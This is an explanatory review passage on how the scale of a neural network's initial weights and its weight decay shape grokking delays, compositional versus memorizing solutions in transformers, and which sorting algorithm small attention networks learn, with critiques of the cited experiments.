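| Task | Network | Training examples | Initial weights, relative to standard | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three layers, 200 units wide | 1,000 | 9 times | 0.1 to 1 in the main range tested |
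| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | Recurrent network | 1,000 | 6 times | 1 |
| A property of molecules (QM9) | Graph network | 200 | 3 times | 0 |

The delays were milder than on modular arithmetic. The network trained on reviews fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000. With the full set of digits or reviews, training and test error rose and fell together, so there was little delay.

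Liu and colleagues attributed the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They found that solutions that generalize cluster around a certain norm, w_c, while solutions that merely fit the training data are plentiful at larger norms. A network with large initial weights quickly reaches a solution that merely fits the data. If weight decay then shrinks the norm at a steady rate λ, the network reaches w_c after a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, where w₀ is the initial norm. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, and in their experiments it roughly did.

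They also nearly eliminated grokking in modular addition. They started a one-layer transformer at 0.8 times the standard norm and rescaled its weights after every step to keep the norm there. Its training and test accuracy rose almost together. Because they also held the norm fixed during training, the result doesn't show that a smaller initialization alone would have been enough.

Lyu and colleagues objected that the norm alone cannot explain the delay. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not which answer scores highest. Such a network can therefore represent the same classifiers at every norm, so the explanation has to come from how the weights change during training.

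### Why a large start fits first and generalizes later

Lyu and colleagues worked out this movement for networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a power of c, usually c² for two layers. The weights of such a network can be described by their overall scale and their direction, meaning the proportions among them. The network's features depend on the direction.

Suppose a two-layer network starts with weights at scale 100 and an output of zero. A small change in the direction of the weights then changes the output 100² = 10,000 times as much as it would at scale 1. A tiny change in direction is therefore enough to fit the data, so training starts out lazy.

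Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, so weight decay drives most of the change in the weights. It shrinks them all in proportion, and their scale after time t is about 100·exp(−λt). As the scale falls, the direction of the weights has to change a little more to keep fitting the data, but the total change in direction stays small for a long time.

The scale reaches 1 at time ln(100)/λ, which is about 4,600 if λ is 0.001. A tiny turn of the weights is then no longer enough to fit the data, so the network has to use its weights more efficiently by changing its features, and the rich regime begins. At half that time, 2,300, the scale is still 10 and the effect of each turn is still multiplied by 100. This helps explain why test accuracy can stay flat for so long and then jump. Lyu and colleagues proved that for very large starting scales α, the switch is sharp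 and comes at about time ln(α)/λ.

A network can also leave the lazy regime without weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking with plain gradient descent alone. Their main task was to predict the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. The network's initial features were mostly linear, so it first fitted the training data with a partly linear function, and its test error rose. The features kept changing slowly, and test error fell once they aligned with the weighted sum in the target.

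The amount of data mattered here too. With D input variables, a network with fixed features needs about D² examples to learn such a target, while one that adapts its features needs only about D. In one experiment, the network never generalized from 50 examples, but with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalized without a delay.

To separate the effect of lazy training from that of weight norm, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant and left its initial weights unchanged. A larger multiplier makes training lazier, as Chizat and colleagues had shown, and it also lengthened the delay before generalization. A small enough multiplier removed the delay, even on the imitation task of Liu and colleagues with the enlarged weights still in place. In the polynomial task and in addition modulo 23, the weight norm rose while the network grokked, so shrinking weights are not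 necessary for grokking. Large initial weights seem to delay generalization because they make training lazy.

The initial features mattered separately from the scale. When Kumar and colleagues added a small part of the final solution to the random initial weights, the early rise in test error disappeared. They could do this only because they had already calculated the solution.

### When the later solution is worse

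Under this account, the later solution need not be better than the early one. Lyu and colleagues showed this by training the difference-of-squares model from the theory section as a classifier, with large initial weights and a little weight decay. The model's early solution is close to the one that the ℓ2 penalty favors, and its later solution is close to the one that the ℓ1 penalty favors.

In one data set, each of 256 examples had 100,000 inputs, only three of which determined the label. The early solution spread its weight over many inputs and failed on test data, while the later, sparse solution reached 100% test accuracy.

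For the reverse case, they drew 32 examples from a rule that used many inputs and left a wide gap between the two classes. The network soon reached 100% on both training and test data. Much later its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance. They called this misgrokking.

The formula ln(α)/λ implies that larger initial weights would postpone the drop, just as they postpone the improvement in ordinary grokking. Whether the delay is desirable therefore depends on which of the two solutions the designer intends. Lyu and colleagues constructed their data to produce misgrokking in a very simple model, so the experiment shows that misgrokking can happen, but not how often it does.

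### Later confirmations and revisions

Later work has mostly confirmed the two-stage picture. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives both stages for a broad class of regression problems. Training quickly reaches a solution that fits the data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights while the network continues to fit the data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares networks of different depths and designs under matched conditions and finds that weight decay has the most influence on whether and when they grok.

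The length of the delay is less settled. In the formula of Lyu and colleagues, it grows with the logarithm of the starting scale, but in *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) it grew almost linearly with the scale. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived a delay inversely proportional to weight decay when weight decay is weak, and found the predicted scaling in modular addition. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) instead reports that the time to generalization scales as weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling the weight decay shortens it by about a third.

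Researchers also disagree about the role of the weight norm. Luo (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, describes a picture close to that of Liu and colleagues, with random starting points on an outer shell, memorizing solutions on a shell inside it and generalizing solutions at the core. But a smaller norm could be a result of generalization rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out that a network might first find an efficient solution that generalizes, and weight decay could then shrink its weights without harming accuracy.

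The most direct challenge to the lazy-to-rich account concerns transformers. Kumar and colleagues had trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition and reported that their output multiplier also controlled grokking there. With a multiplier of 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising the multiplier to 1.4 brought it back.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found a confound in the transformer experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who divided the learning rate by the square of the multiplier to keep training steps comparable. This correction is right for squared error and plain gradient descent. But the transformer was trained with the AdamW optimizer, which already cancels most of the multiplier's effect on step size, so the correction itself changes the step size. Common versions of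 AdamW also multiply weight decay by the learning rate. Raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 therefore cuts both the learning rate and the effective weight decay to about an eighth, which more than cancels a fivefold increase in weight decay.

When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed, and larger multipliers led to faster generalization. The network's features also changed throughout training, with no sign of a long lazy stage. Their criticism does not apply to the polynomial experiments, which used squared error and plain gradient descent. But laziness alone no longer convincingly explains the delay in transformers.

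Smaller initial weights can also delay generalization. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved a model in which one weak input determines the label and many noise inputs can help fit the training data by coincidence. The network fits much of the training data through the noise inputs and learns the useful input slowly. The delay grows as the initial weights on the useful input shrink. For their experiment with 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and no weight decay, their formula adds about 1,150 units of training time for every tenfold reduction in the useful input's initial contribution. Shrinking all the weights would also shrink those on the useful input, so the best starting scale depends on how large the useful input's initial weights need to be.

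A designer can also start with better features. According to *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have shortened the delay in generalization by transferring a weaker model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol.

### Different timing or a different final solution

These experiments strongly support the claim that the starting scale affects how long a network takes to generalize. In several of them, the final solution also appears to be much the same across starting scales. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, the trained embeddings clustered around 0.4 and −0.4 whatever the starting scale. Gning and Dohmatob's model has only one best solution when examples outnumber noise inputs, and training reaches it from almost any starting point. In that case, the starting point can change only the delay, so the model cannot be used to test whether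 the starting point could select between solutions.

The table-completion task of Woodworth and colleagues is a better test, because many tables fit the known entries. Without weight decay, their model never recovered the missing entries when its initial weights were large. Lyu and colleagues trained a similar model on 5% of a 97-by-97 multiplication table, with large initial weights and a little weight decay. It fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the missing entries dropped sharply only after about a million. They also proved that, given enough known entries of a sufficiently simple table, training with weight decay ends close to the true table whatever the starting scale, so large initial weights delay generalization rather than prevent it.

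Without weight decay, there is some evidence that the initialization changes the final solution. Kumar and colleagues' laziest networks still had the highest test error when training ended, and in the limit of extreme laziness the features never change. But the difference does not always last, since Liu and colleagues' molecule network generalized without weight decay, and Lyu and colleagues' modular addition network gradually did too.

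The absence of grokking in a finite run does not by itself show whether an initialization favors generalization. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) lists three reasons a run might show no grokking: the network is stuck in the lazy regime, it learned good features so early that there was no delay, or it learned features that do not generalize. Only the second is a success, though a network in the lazy regime might still generalize if trained longer.

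Timing can still determine the result when the training budget is limited, because if training stops before the switch, the network keeps the early solution, whether or not it is the intended one.

These experiments mostly tested networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they leave open whether the starting scale can select an intended rule. In modular addition, a network that has memorized the training sums fails on the test sums, so test accuracy shows that it hasn't generalized. But test accuracy wouldn't show which rule a network had learned if two rules both passed the test, such as counting parentheses and checking that they nest correctly.

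## Composition experiments: starting scale and whether transformers reason or memorize

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with different initial weight sizes on an arithmetic task, then tested them on inputs for which competing rules give different answers. Networks with smaller initial weights tended to learn separate operations and combine them in new ways, while those with larger initial weights tended to memorize particular combinations. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained smaller transformers on a similar task and found that initial weights of moderate size worked best. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments covered mostly different weight sizes.

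### The anchor-function task

Each input is a sequence of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4 are anchors, and each stands for an operation: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Every sequence contains two anchors side by side, and the network has to apply both operations to the number just before them and ignore the other numbers. If a sequence begins 23, 1, 2, the correct output is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

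Four anchors make 16 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on 14 of these with correct answers. For the pair (3, 4), they deliberately used a wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and they left (4, 3) out of training. On the missing pair, a network that has learned the four operations should answer x − 10, while one that has learned to ignore the order of the anchors should copy x − 6 from (3, 4). The training data don't determine which answer is right, so the test measures which rule the network learned.

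In transformers with one attention head and two to six layers, smaller initial weights led to the answer x − 10 and larger ones to x − 6. With still larger weights, the deeper networks failed even on new examples of pairs they had trained on. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over three seeds, keeping the best of nine learning rates for each seed and each answer. The results therefore show what a network can reach from a given starting scale with a well-chosen learning rate, and a typical run may differ. A larger network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, showed the same trend over four runs.

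A follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training, so that composing the operations was the only correct solution. With the largest initial weights, the network did poorly even on the trained pairs. With moderate weights, it handled new examples of the trained pairs but failed on the two missing pairs. With the smallest weights, it handled new examples of the trained pairs and the missing pairs as well. Stronger weight decay shifted the results in the same direction as smaller initial weights.

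The 2024 experiments lasted about 92,000 steps. At the learning rates used, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about a tenth in that time. In a longer run, networks with larger initial weights might have switched to the other solution much later, as in grokking.

### What composing networks look like inside

Zhang and colleagues explain the preference by how much each solution requires a network to learn. Composing requires four operations, ignoring the order of the anchors requires ten mappings (one for each unordered pair), and memorizing every example requires far more. Training has to enlarge small initial weights to fit the data, and they suggest that it therefore reaches the solution that needs the least growth.

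They traced how information moved through two-layer networks of each kind. In a network that ignored order, the first layer merged the two anchors, and the second layer combined the result with the number they applied to. In a composing network, the first layer copied that number to each anchor's position, and the second layer combined the two results.

Zhang and colleagues also found condensation in the composing networks, meaning that the incoming weights of many neurons in a layer point in nearly the same few directions. Such a layer behaves like a much smaller one. The embeddings of the numbers also formed an orderly pattern with steps of 3 and 4. This pattern suits the task because every difference between two of the operations is a sum of 3s and 4s (adding 5 and subtracting 2, for example, differ by 7). Networks with larger initial weights showed neither feature.

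These observations do not establish that condensation causes composition, but Zhang and colleagues tested a prediction of their account. They changed the answers to an increasing number of pairs to break the rule. Each exception should slow a network that relies on the four operations, while a network that memorizes pairs should learn an exception as easily as any other pair. Over nine trials per setting, exceptions slowed the networks with smaller initial weights and made little difference to those with larger ones.

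More condensation is not always better. Ali measured roughly how many directions the attention layers were using a fifth of the way through training, on a scale from 1 to 64. Networks that used about 32 directions later reached an average OOD accuracy of 93%, while groups that averaged about 42 and about 22 ended at 14% and 11%, respectively. Ali produced these differences by changing the weight decay, so these results don't isolate the effect of condensation either.

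### Why the rule can come before the exceptions

The composing solution needs less growth, but that does not explain how gradient descent finds it. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, looked for an explanation in the first steps of training. Their data set had ten reasoning anchors and ten memory anchors. The reasoning anchors were the numbers 11 to 20, each of which was added to the number before it. The memory anchors had randomly chosen answers that the network could only memorize.

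A two-layer transformer with larger initial weights learned the additions and the random answers at about the same speed, and its loss on unseen pairs of reasoning anchors barely changed. With smaller initial weights, it learned the additions much earlier than the random answers and also got the unseen pairs right.

When all the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost the same for every input. The first updates to a symbol's embedding then depend mainly on which answers occur in the examples containing that symbol. For a simplified network without attention, Yao and colleagues derived

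dw_s/dt = r_s (P_s − 1/V) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ

w_s is the embedding of symbol s, r_s is how often s occurs, P_s is the frequency of each answer among examples containing s, V is the number of possible answers, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers. Only r_s and P_s differ between symbols.

In the training data, examples with reasoning anchor s have an average answer of about s + 86, which is 98 for anchor 12 and 105 for anchor 19. The updates therefore push the embeddings of these two anchors apart and keep those of neighboring anchors similar. The memory anchors all have the same distribution of random answers, so their embeddings move in the same direction and the network distinguishes them poorly. Adding attention changes little at this stage because tiny weights make attention nearly uniform, so each position averages everything up to that point.

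By this argument, any symbol with a distinctive set of answers gets a head start, whether or not it follows a rule. Yao and colleagues confirmed this with a second memory task, in which the answers were still random but their range depended on the anchors. The network learned these answers much faster than the ordinary random ones. The apparent preference for reasoning may therefore be partly a preference for symbols whose average answers are informative.

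They also trained a GPT-2 model from small initial weights on a mixture of logic questions (PrOntoQA) and simple children's stories (TinyStories). Its loss fell faster on the logic questions, and early in training the embeddings of words in those questions had an average similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.53 for words in the stories. This fits the theory, but PrOntoQA's formulaic sentences are also easier to predict than stories.

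### Larger and more natural tasks

The clearest result outside arithmetic comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues varied only the initial weights of a small image generator. Its training images covered four of the eight combinations of size, color and shape. When the prompt specified a small red circle, the generator drew a triangle if it had started with standard weights and the requested circle if it had started with smaller ones.

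They also ran two language tests of composition. In SCAN, a network translates commands into actions. It saw "turn left" only on its own during training and then had to carry it out as part of longer commands. In COGS, a network translates sentences into logical formulas. With 20,000 training examples, two settings exceeded 99% on familiar sentence patterns, but the one with smaller initial weights did clearly better on unfamiliar ones. That setting also had more weight decay in both tests, so the starting scale may not be what helped.

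The same problem affects the largest experiments. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 0.9 and 2.4 billion weights and then fine-tuned them. On grade-school math problems, smaller initial weights combined with ten times the weight decay raised the smaller model's score from 21.8% to 40.2% and the larger model's from 52.8% to 63.8%. They reduced the larger model's initial weights by only about half, because training became unstable when the weights started much smaller.

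Hang and colleagues separated the two factors in models with 180 million weights. Average scores on eight tests were:

| Weight decay | Largest initial weights | Standard initial weights | Smallest initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Reducing the initial weights from the largest to the standard size helped when weight decay was weak, but going below the standard size added little. With strong weight decay, the starting scale made almost no difference, and the trained weights ended at similar sizes regardless of their initial size. Most of the improvement in the larger models therefore probably came from weight decay. These scores measure general ability and don't show which of two competing rules a model learned.

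### Moderate weights and the timing of weight decay

Ali used a different version of the anchor task, with 16 keys and eight anchors. Each anchor stands for a fixed random permutation of the keys. A two-layer transformer with a width of 64 receives a key and two anchors and has to apply both permutations in order. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors, with every key, and is tested on the other 19.

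Ali first varied the starting scale and the strength of a constant weight decay, with three seeds for each combination. Without weight decay, OOD accuracy was between 13% and 17% at every starting scale. Ali calls this chance, though guessing among the 16 keys would give about 6%. Accuracy was highest, at 90%, when the initial weights were 0.8 times the standard. With too much weight decay, accuracy was as low as with none.

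Ali then used 12 seeds per starting scale and applied weight decay for only part of training. At 1.1 times the standard scale, all 12 networks passed 50% OOD accuracy, with an average of 97%. At half the standard scale, eight of 12 did, with an average of 64%. If scale made no difference, all four failures would land in the group with smaller weights about 5% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The gap in average accuracy is more convincing, but Ali chose the period of weight decay separately for each scale, so the groups may have differed in more than their initial weights.

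The timing experiments used 0.8 times the standard scale, 20,000 training steps and three or four seeds. Weight decay during only the first 5,000 steps gave an OOD accuracy of 15%, the same as no weight decay. The same weight decay between steps 5,000 and 10,000 gave 93%, slightly more than the 91% from weaker weight decay throughout. Starting the 5,000-step period at step 100 instead of step 0 raised accuracy to 61%, and starting it at step 400 raised it to 93%. Ali concluded that a critical window early in training determines whether a network composes or memorizes.

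### The two-timescale argument

Ali explains the window with a simplified model that has one path for memorizing and another for composing. Its output for key k and anchors i and j is

M_ij e_k + (u_jᵀ W₂ u_i) W₁ e_k

where e_k represents the key and u_i and u_j represent the anchors. The first term has a separate table M_ij for each pair of anchors. Because this term contains only one set of weights, its learning speed does not depend on the starting scale. The second term shares W₁ and W₂ across all pairs. As in any product of two layers, the gradient for each contains the other, so smaller initial weights slow both down. Ali calculates that the speed of this path grows with the square of the starting scale. Halving the initial weights would make composing take four times as long and leave memorizing as fast as before.

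The effect of weight decay should then change during training. At the very start, neither path has learned much, so shrinking both does not favor composing. Once the tables fit the data, weight decay shrinks them and the error returns, which the shared weights can then learn to reduce. If the initial weights are too small, the shared weights may not finish learning before training ends, which would explain the failures at half the standard scale.

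The model's second path cannot carry out the task. For a given key, this path multiplies the same vector W₁e_k by a different number for each pair of anchors, but the right answers for different pairs are different keys, which would need vectors in different directions. The model can therefore illustrate why a product of layers learns slowly, but it doesn't show a network learning to compose.

The paper's time estimates are also inconsistent. Ali calculates that composing should take about 640 steps at half the standard scale, but this omits the learning rate, which the paper includes elsewhere. Dividing by the learning rate of 0.003 gives about 214,000 steps, more than ten times the length of training. By that estimate, most networks at this scale should have failed, but eight of 12 succeeded.

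### How strong is the evidence for a critical window?

Ali kept each period of weight decay at 5,000 steps, so starting it later also made it end later. When it started at step 400, it ended at step 5,400. The improvement could have come from skipping the first 400 steps or from adding 400 at the end. Constant weight decay worked even though it included the first steps, so early weight decay does not prevent composing, at least when it is weaker and continues. Ali could separate the two explanations by changing the start and keeping the end fixed.

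The paper also contradicts itself about the latest period, from step 15,000 to step 20,000. Its summary of contributions gives chance-level accuracy for this period, but its results section gives 73.5%. The theory predicts that weight decay applied after the window has no effect. If the 73.5% figure is right, late weight decay still helps a good deal, and the window has no clear end.

Most experiments used only three seeds, so the averages are unstable. Constant weight decay gave 91% in one experiment and 77% in another with the same stated settings. As written, the training procedure multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so over 5,000 steps weight decay would shrink the weights by only about 6%, which seems too little to explain such a large effect.

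Some of the pattern held when Ali changed the setup. When plain gradient descent with momentum replaced AdamW, weight decay in the second quarter of training gave 99% and early weight decay gave 32%. In four-layer networks, weight decay in the middle periods averaged about 50%, compared with 10% in the earliest.

This result did not extend to other tasks. In modular addition, constant weight decay led to generalization after about 700 steps, and restricting the decay to the middle of training delayed generalization to about 3,500 steps. On a part of SCAN that tests new uses of "jump", no schedule produced any fully correct outputs. Ali suggests that timing matters only when a network can reach both a memorizing and a composing solution, which these small networks could not do on SCAN.

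### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Zhang and colleagues and Ali both describe the starting scale with the symbol γ, but they define it in opposite directions. For Zhang and colleagues, the standard deviation of the initial weights is d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For Ali it is γ/√d, so a larger γ means larger weights. Converting both to actual sizes, for layers that take the network's full width as input, gives:

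| Experiment | Standard deviation of initial weights | Relative to the standard 1/√d | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, d = 400, γ = 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.17 | Composes |
| Zhang and colleagues, d = 400, γ = 0.5 | 0.050 | 1 | Ignores order |
| Ali, d = 64, γ = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 8 of 12 seeds above 50% |
| Ali, d = 64, γ = 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.7 | 12 of 12 seeds above 50% |
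| Ali, d = 64, γ = 1.1 | 0.138 | 1.1 | 12 of 12 seeds above 50% |

Ali's smallest weights were larger than those of the network that ignored order, and more than seven times as large as those of the network that composed. Because the networks differ in width, it may be fairer to compare their scales relative to the standard scale. By that measure, Ali's range includes the scale of the network that ignored order, but its lower end is still three times the scale of the network that composed.

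Hang and colleagues argue for holding the exponent γ in d^(−γ) fixed as networks grow. Ali's networks had exponents from about 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.8 for the network in Zhang and colleagues' clearest example of composing. So by every measure, Ali did not test initial weights as small as that network's. Matching that network's exponent at a width of 64 would take a standard deviation of about 0.036, a little over half of Ali's smallest value.

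The findings still partly disagree. Yao and colleagues count initial weights with any exponent above 0.5 as small, but Ali found that smaller weights did worse within that range. At the standard scale, Ali's networks composed with the help of weight decay, while the network of Zhang and colleagues did not.

The tasks may explain part of this. In the arithmetic version, the order of the operations does not affect the result, so a network can ignore order instead of composing the operations. Random permutations usually give different results in different orders, so Ali's networks did not have this alternative.

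Permutations also remove the head start that Yao and colleagues described. When an anchor adds 5, the answers in its examples are higher on average than those for an anchor that adds less. When anchors instead reshuffle all 16 keys, every key is an equally common answer for every anchor. By Yao and colleagues' formula, the first updates would then push all the anchors' embeddings in the same direction. Small initial weights would slow composing down without the early advantage they give in arithmetic. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could train the same network on additions and on permutations over the same range of initial weights.

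### What one synthetic task can show

The 2024 experiments give good evidence that the starting scale can affect which rule a network applies to a case its training data did not settle, at least within a fixed training time. They also used far more varied training examples than the solvable models allow, and a kind of network similar to those used in practice.

The composition experiments do not give a starting scale that designers can reuse for other tasks. Even replacing additions with permutations may change which initial weights work best, and strong weight decay can make the starting scale nearly irrelevant. Composing is also the intended rule only because the researchers designed the task that way. Real data contain many exceptions that a network should remember, like irregular verbs, and networks with smaller initial weights were slower to learn exceptions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge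 this drawback and suggest larger initial weights for tasks that depend on memorizing text and smaller ones for tasks like writing code, so the designer has to decide beforehand which kind of task it is.

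## Steering between two rules that fit the training data equally well

In their composition experiments, Zhang and colleagues scaled all the initial weights together. Gatmiry and colleagues instead made one layer's initial weights slightly larger than the other's, which was enough to determine which of two sorting algorithms their networks learned. Both algorithms sort lists of the training length almost perfectly, but only one also sorts longer lists. This experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a designer can choose a rule through the starting weights.

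### Two ways to sort a list

Each network received 16 different whole numbers in random order and had to write them out from smallest to largest. Each network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head gives every earlier position in the input a weight and takes a weighted average of the information there. Gatmiry and colleagues gave the networks no information about absolute position, because networks that rely on it can't handle lists longer than those in training.

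At each step, the network has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one it wrote. If the list contains 12, 15, 41 and 90 and the network has just written 12, the next number is 15. The gap is the difference between these two numbers, here 3.

After training, Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second layer's attention. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while others sorted almost none, with hardly any in between. Switching off the first layer's attention ruined every network's performance. Some networks had therefore learned a one-stage algorithm, which needs only the first layer's attention, and others a two-stage algorithm, which needs both.

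In a one-stage network, the first layer attends to an average of about 3.6 numbers just above the current one, and the rest of the network seems to pick the right one from this mixture. In a two-stage network, each layer attends to only about 1.5 numbers. The second layer gives the correct next number the most attention about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first.

The first layer alone seems to handle gaps of 1, while larger gaps need the second layer. With the second layer's attention switched off, most two-stage networks could still find the next number when the gap was 1, but they failed at larger gaps. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number a little above the current one, the second layer usually attended to a number between the two. The second layer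 then only has to rank the numbers in a narrow range, which is easier than ranking them all.

### Why small gaps matter

If a list has K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and on average K/N of the gaps are 1. If N is 128, a list of 16 has an average gap of 7.6, and about one gap in eight is 1. In a list of 64, the average gap is about 2, and about half the gaps are 1. A list of 128 contains every number, so every gap is 1.

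One-stage networks have trouble when many numbers are close together. They fail on lists of consecutive numbers even at the training length, but such lists are so rare in training that the failure barely affects the loss. In longer lists, numbers are normally close together. At eight times the training length, the first layer of a one-stage network spread its attention over 8.7 numbers, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

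The two algorithms therefore fit equally well only on the lists that training is likely to contain. A designer could have told them apart by testing lists of consecutive numbers, without making the lists longer.

### Making one layer's initial weights larger

Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 networks at each setting, with a different seed for the initial weights of each and the same order of training data:

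| Scale of first layer's initial weights | Scale of second layer's initial weights | Networks that learned the two-stage algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0% |

An increase of 20% or 30% in one layer was enough to bring all 100 networks to the same algorithm, which is a very large effect for such a small change. The design could still fail occasionally, since a method that works 97% of the time would succeed 100 times in a row about one time in 20.

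The designer could also have kept equal starting weights, trained several networks and picked one that sorted long lists. At a success rate of 26%, this would take about four attempts on average. Training a small network four times takes little compute, so steering saves little. It would save much more on a model that costs millions of dollars to train, but nobody has shown that the method works on such models.

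### Does the larger layer learn first?

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients and so develops useful structure first. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything, the loss is already low and little gradient remains to train the second. In one-stage networks, the second layer's attention almost never falls on the number the network is about to output, as one would expect if the task had never required that layer.

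Analysis of simpler networks supports this idea. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks that sum the outputs of several parallel pathways. Each layer's gradient is again multiplied by the other layers' weights, so if the weights in one three-layer pathway start 1.3 times as large as those in another, they start growing 1.3² = 1.69 times as fast. The gap widens as training continues, and with small training steps one pathway ends up producing nearly all of the output.

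*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) describes a similar race between two hidden units. A unit learns faster if its output weight starts much larger than its input weights. If its lead over the other unit is large enough, it finishes learning the task before the other begins.

The comparison is inexact because the sorting network's layers are stacked. But each layer adds its result to a shared running total, so the first layer's result can reach the output without passing through the second layer's attention.

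A more similar experiment gave a less clear result. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy whatever followed it. This task requires two attention layers, so a network can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The researchers varied the initial strength of two components and recorded which pair of layers the network used after training.

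The pair of layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own component started large, as expected. But the pair of layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger component that it didn't use, and the pair of layers 1 and 2 needed both its own component and one belonging to layers 2 and 3 to start large. Musat and colleagues suggest that this second component helped by strengthening one rival, which then held back the other. Making one candidate larger may be enough when there are only two, as in sorting, but with three a designer has to know how they interact.

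An early lead can also disappear later in training. Kim and Lee showed that when one pathway computes the whole function, the loss rises steeply around the solution. If the learning rate is too high for that steepness, the weights oscillate, and the oscillations shift part of the computation to the other pathways. For two pathways of 20 layers each, splitting the computation equally makes the loss about half as steep. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network. A difference in starting weights that determines the result at one learning rate might therefore have no lasting effect at a higher one.

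### Where the method stops working or stops being needed

Gatmiry and colleagues found no such orderly effect on sorting when they changed the scale of both layers' initial weights together. Networks with very small initial weights learned each algorithm about half the time, and those with very large ones nearly always learned the one-stage algorithm. At scales in between, the favored algorithm varied with no clear pattern.

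A second-layer scale of 0.013 reliably produced the two-stage algorithm, but not always the full ability that Gatmiry and colleagues wanted from it. Some of the networks sorted long lists less well than ordinary two-stage networks. The worst of them seemed to rely too much on the second layer, with less division of labor between small and large gaps. Gatmiry and colleagues still counted these networks as two-stage because they failed without the second layer's attention.

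The task and the size of the network also affect which algorithm the network learns. With equal starting scales, nearly all networks were one-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, widening the network's internal representation from 32 to 80 dimensions reduced the share of two-stage networks from 100% to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that networks use the second layer when the task is hard for their capacity. They tested unequal starting weights with numbers up to 128, so the same 30% increase may be too much or too little for other tasks or network sizes.

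Steering was weaker in four-layer networks. With equal starting scales, none of the 50 networks could sort using only the first layer's attention. Halving the initial weights of the other three layers produced 14 networks that could. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while all the networks that needed at least two layers succeeded. Equal starting scales were therefore the better choice for sorting long lists.

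Adding a second attention head to each layer eliminated the failure on long lists. In one set of two-layer networks with two heads per layer, every network was one-stage and sorted long lists. Even single-layer networks with two heads sorted them. The failure is therefore specific to one-stage networks with a single head, and adding a head is a simpler fix than choosing the starting weights.

### When the simpler solution is better

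Two stages work better than one for sorting, but not for finding only the smallest number in a list. On that task, the one-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues did better on longer lists.

The reason seems to be that the two solutions fail on different inputs. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. One-stage networks handled those lists better but did worse with duplicates, which this task allowed. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the smallest number's attention score must be higher by more than log n for it to receive more attention than all those copies together. A second layer may help a network make such fine distinctions, but on this task crowding near the minimum seems to have mattered more.

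The third task was to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with more kinds of coin, but the link was weaker than in sorting, and the networks did not split cleanly into two groups.

To predict how a solution will do on new inputs, a designer needs to know which inputs it gets wrong and whether those inputs will become more common. The number of layers it uses is not enough to predict this. Gatmiry and colleagues could choose the right direction to steer on the sorting task only because they had tested both kinds of network on long lists.

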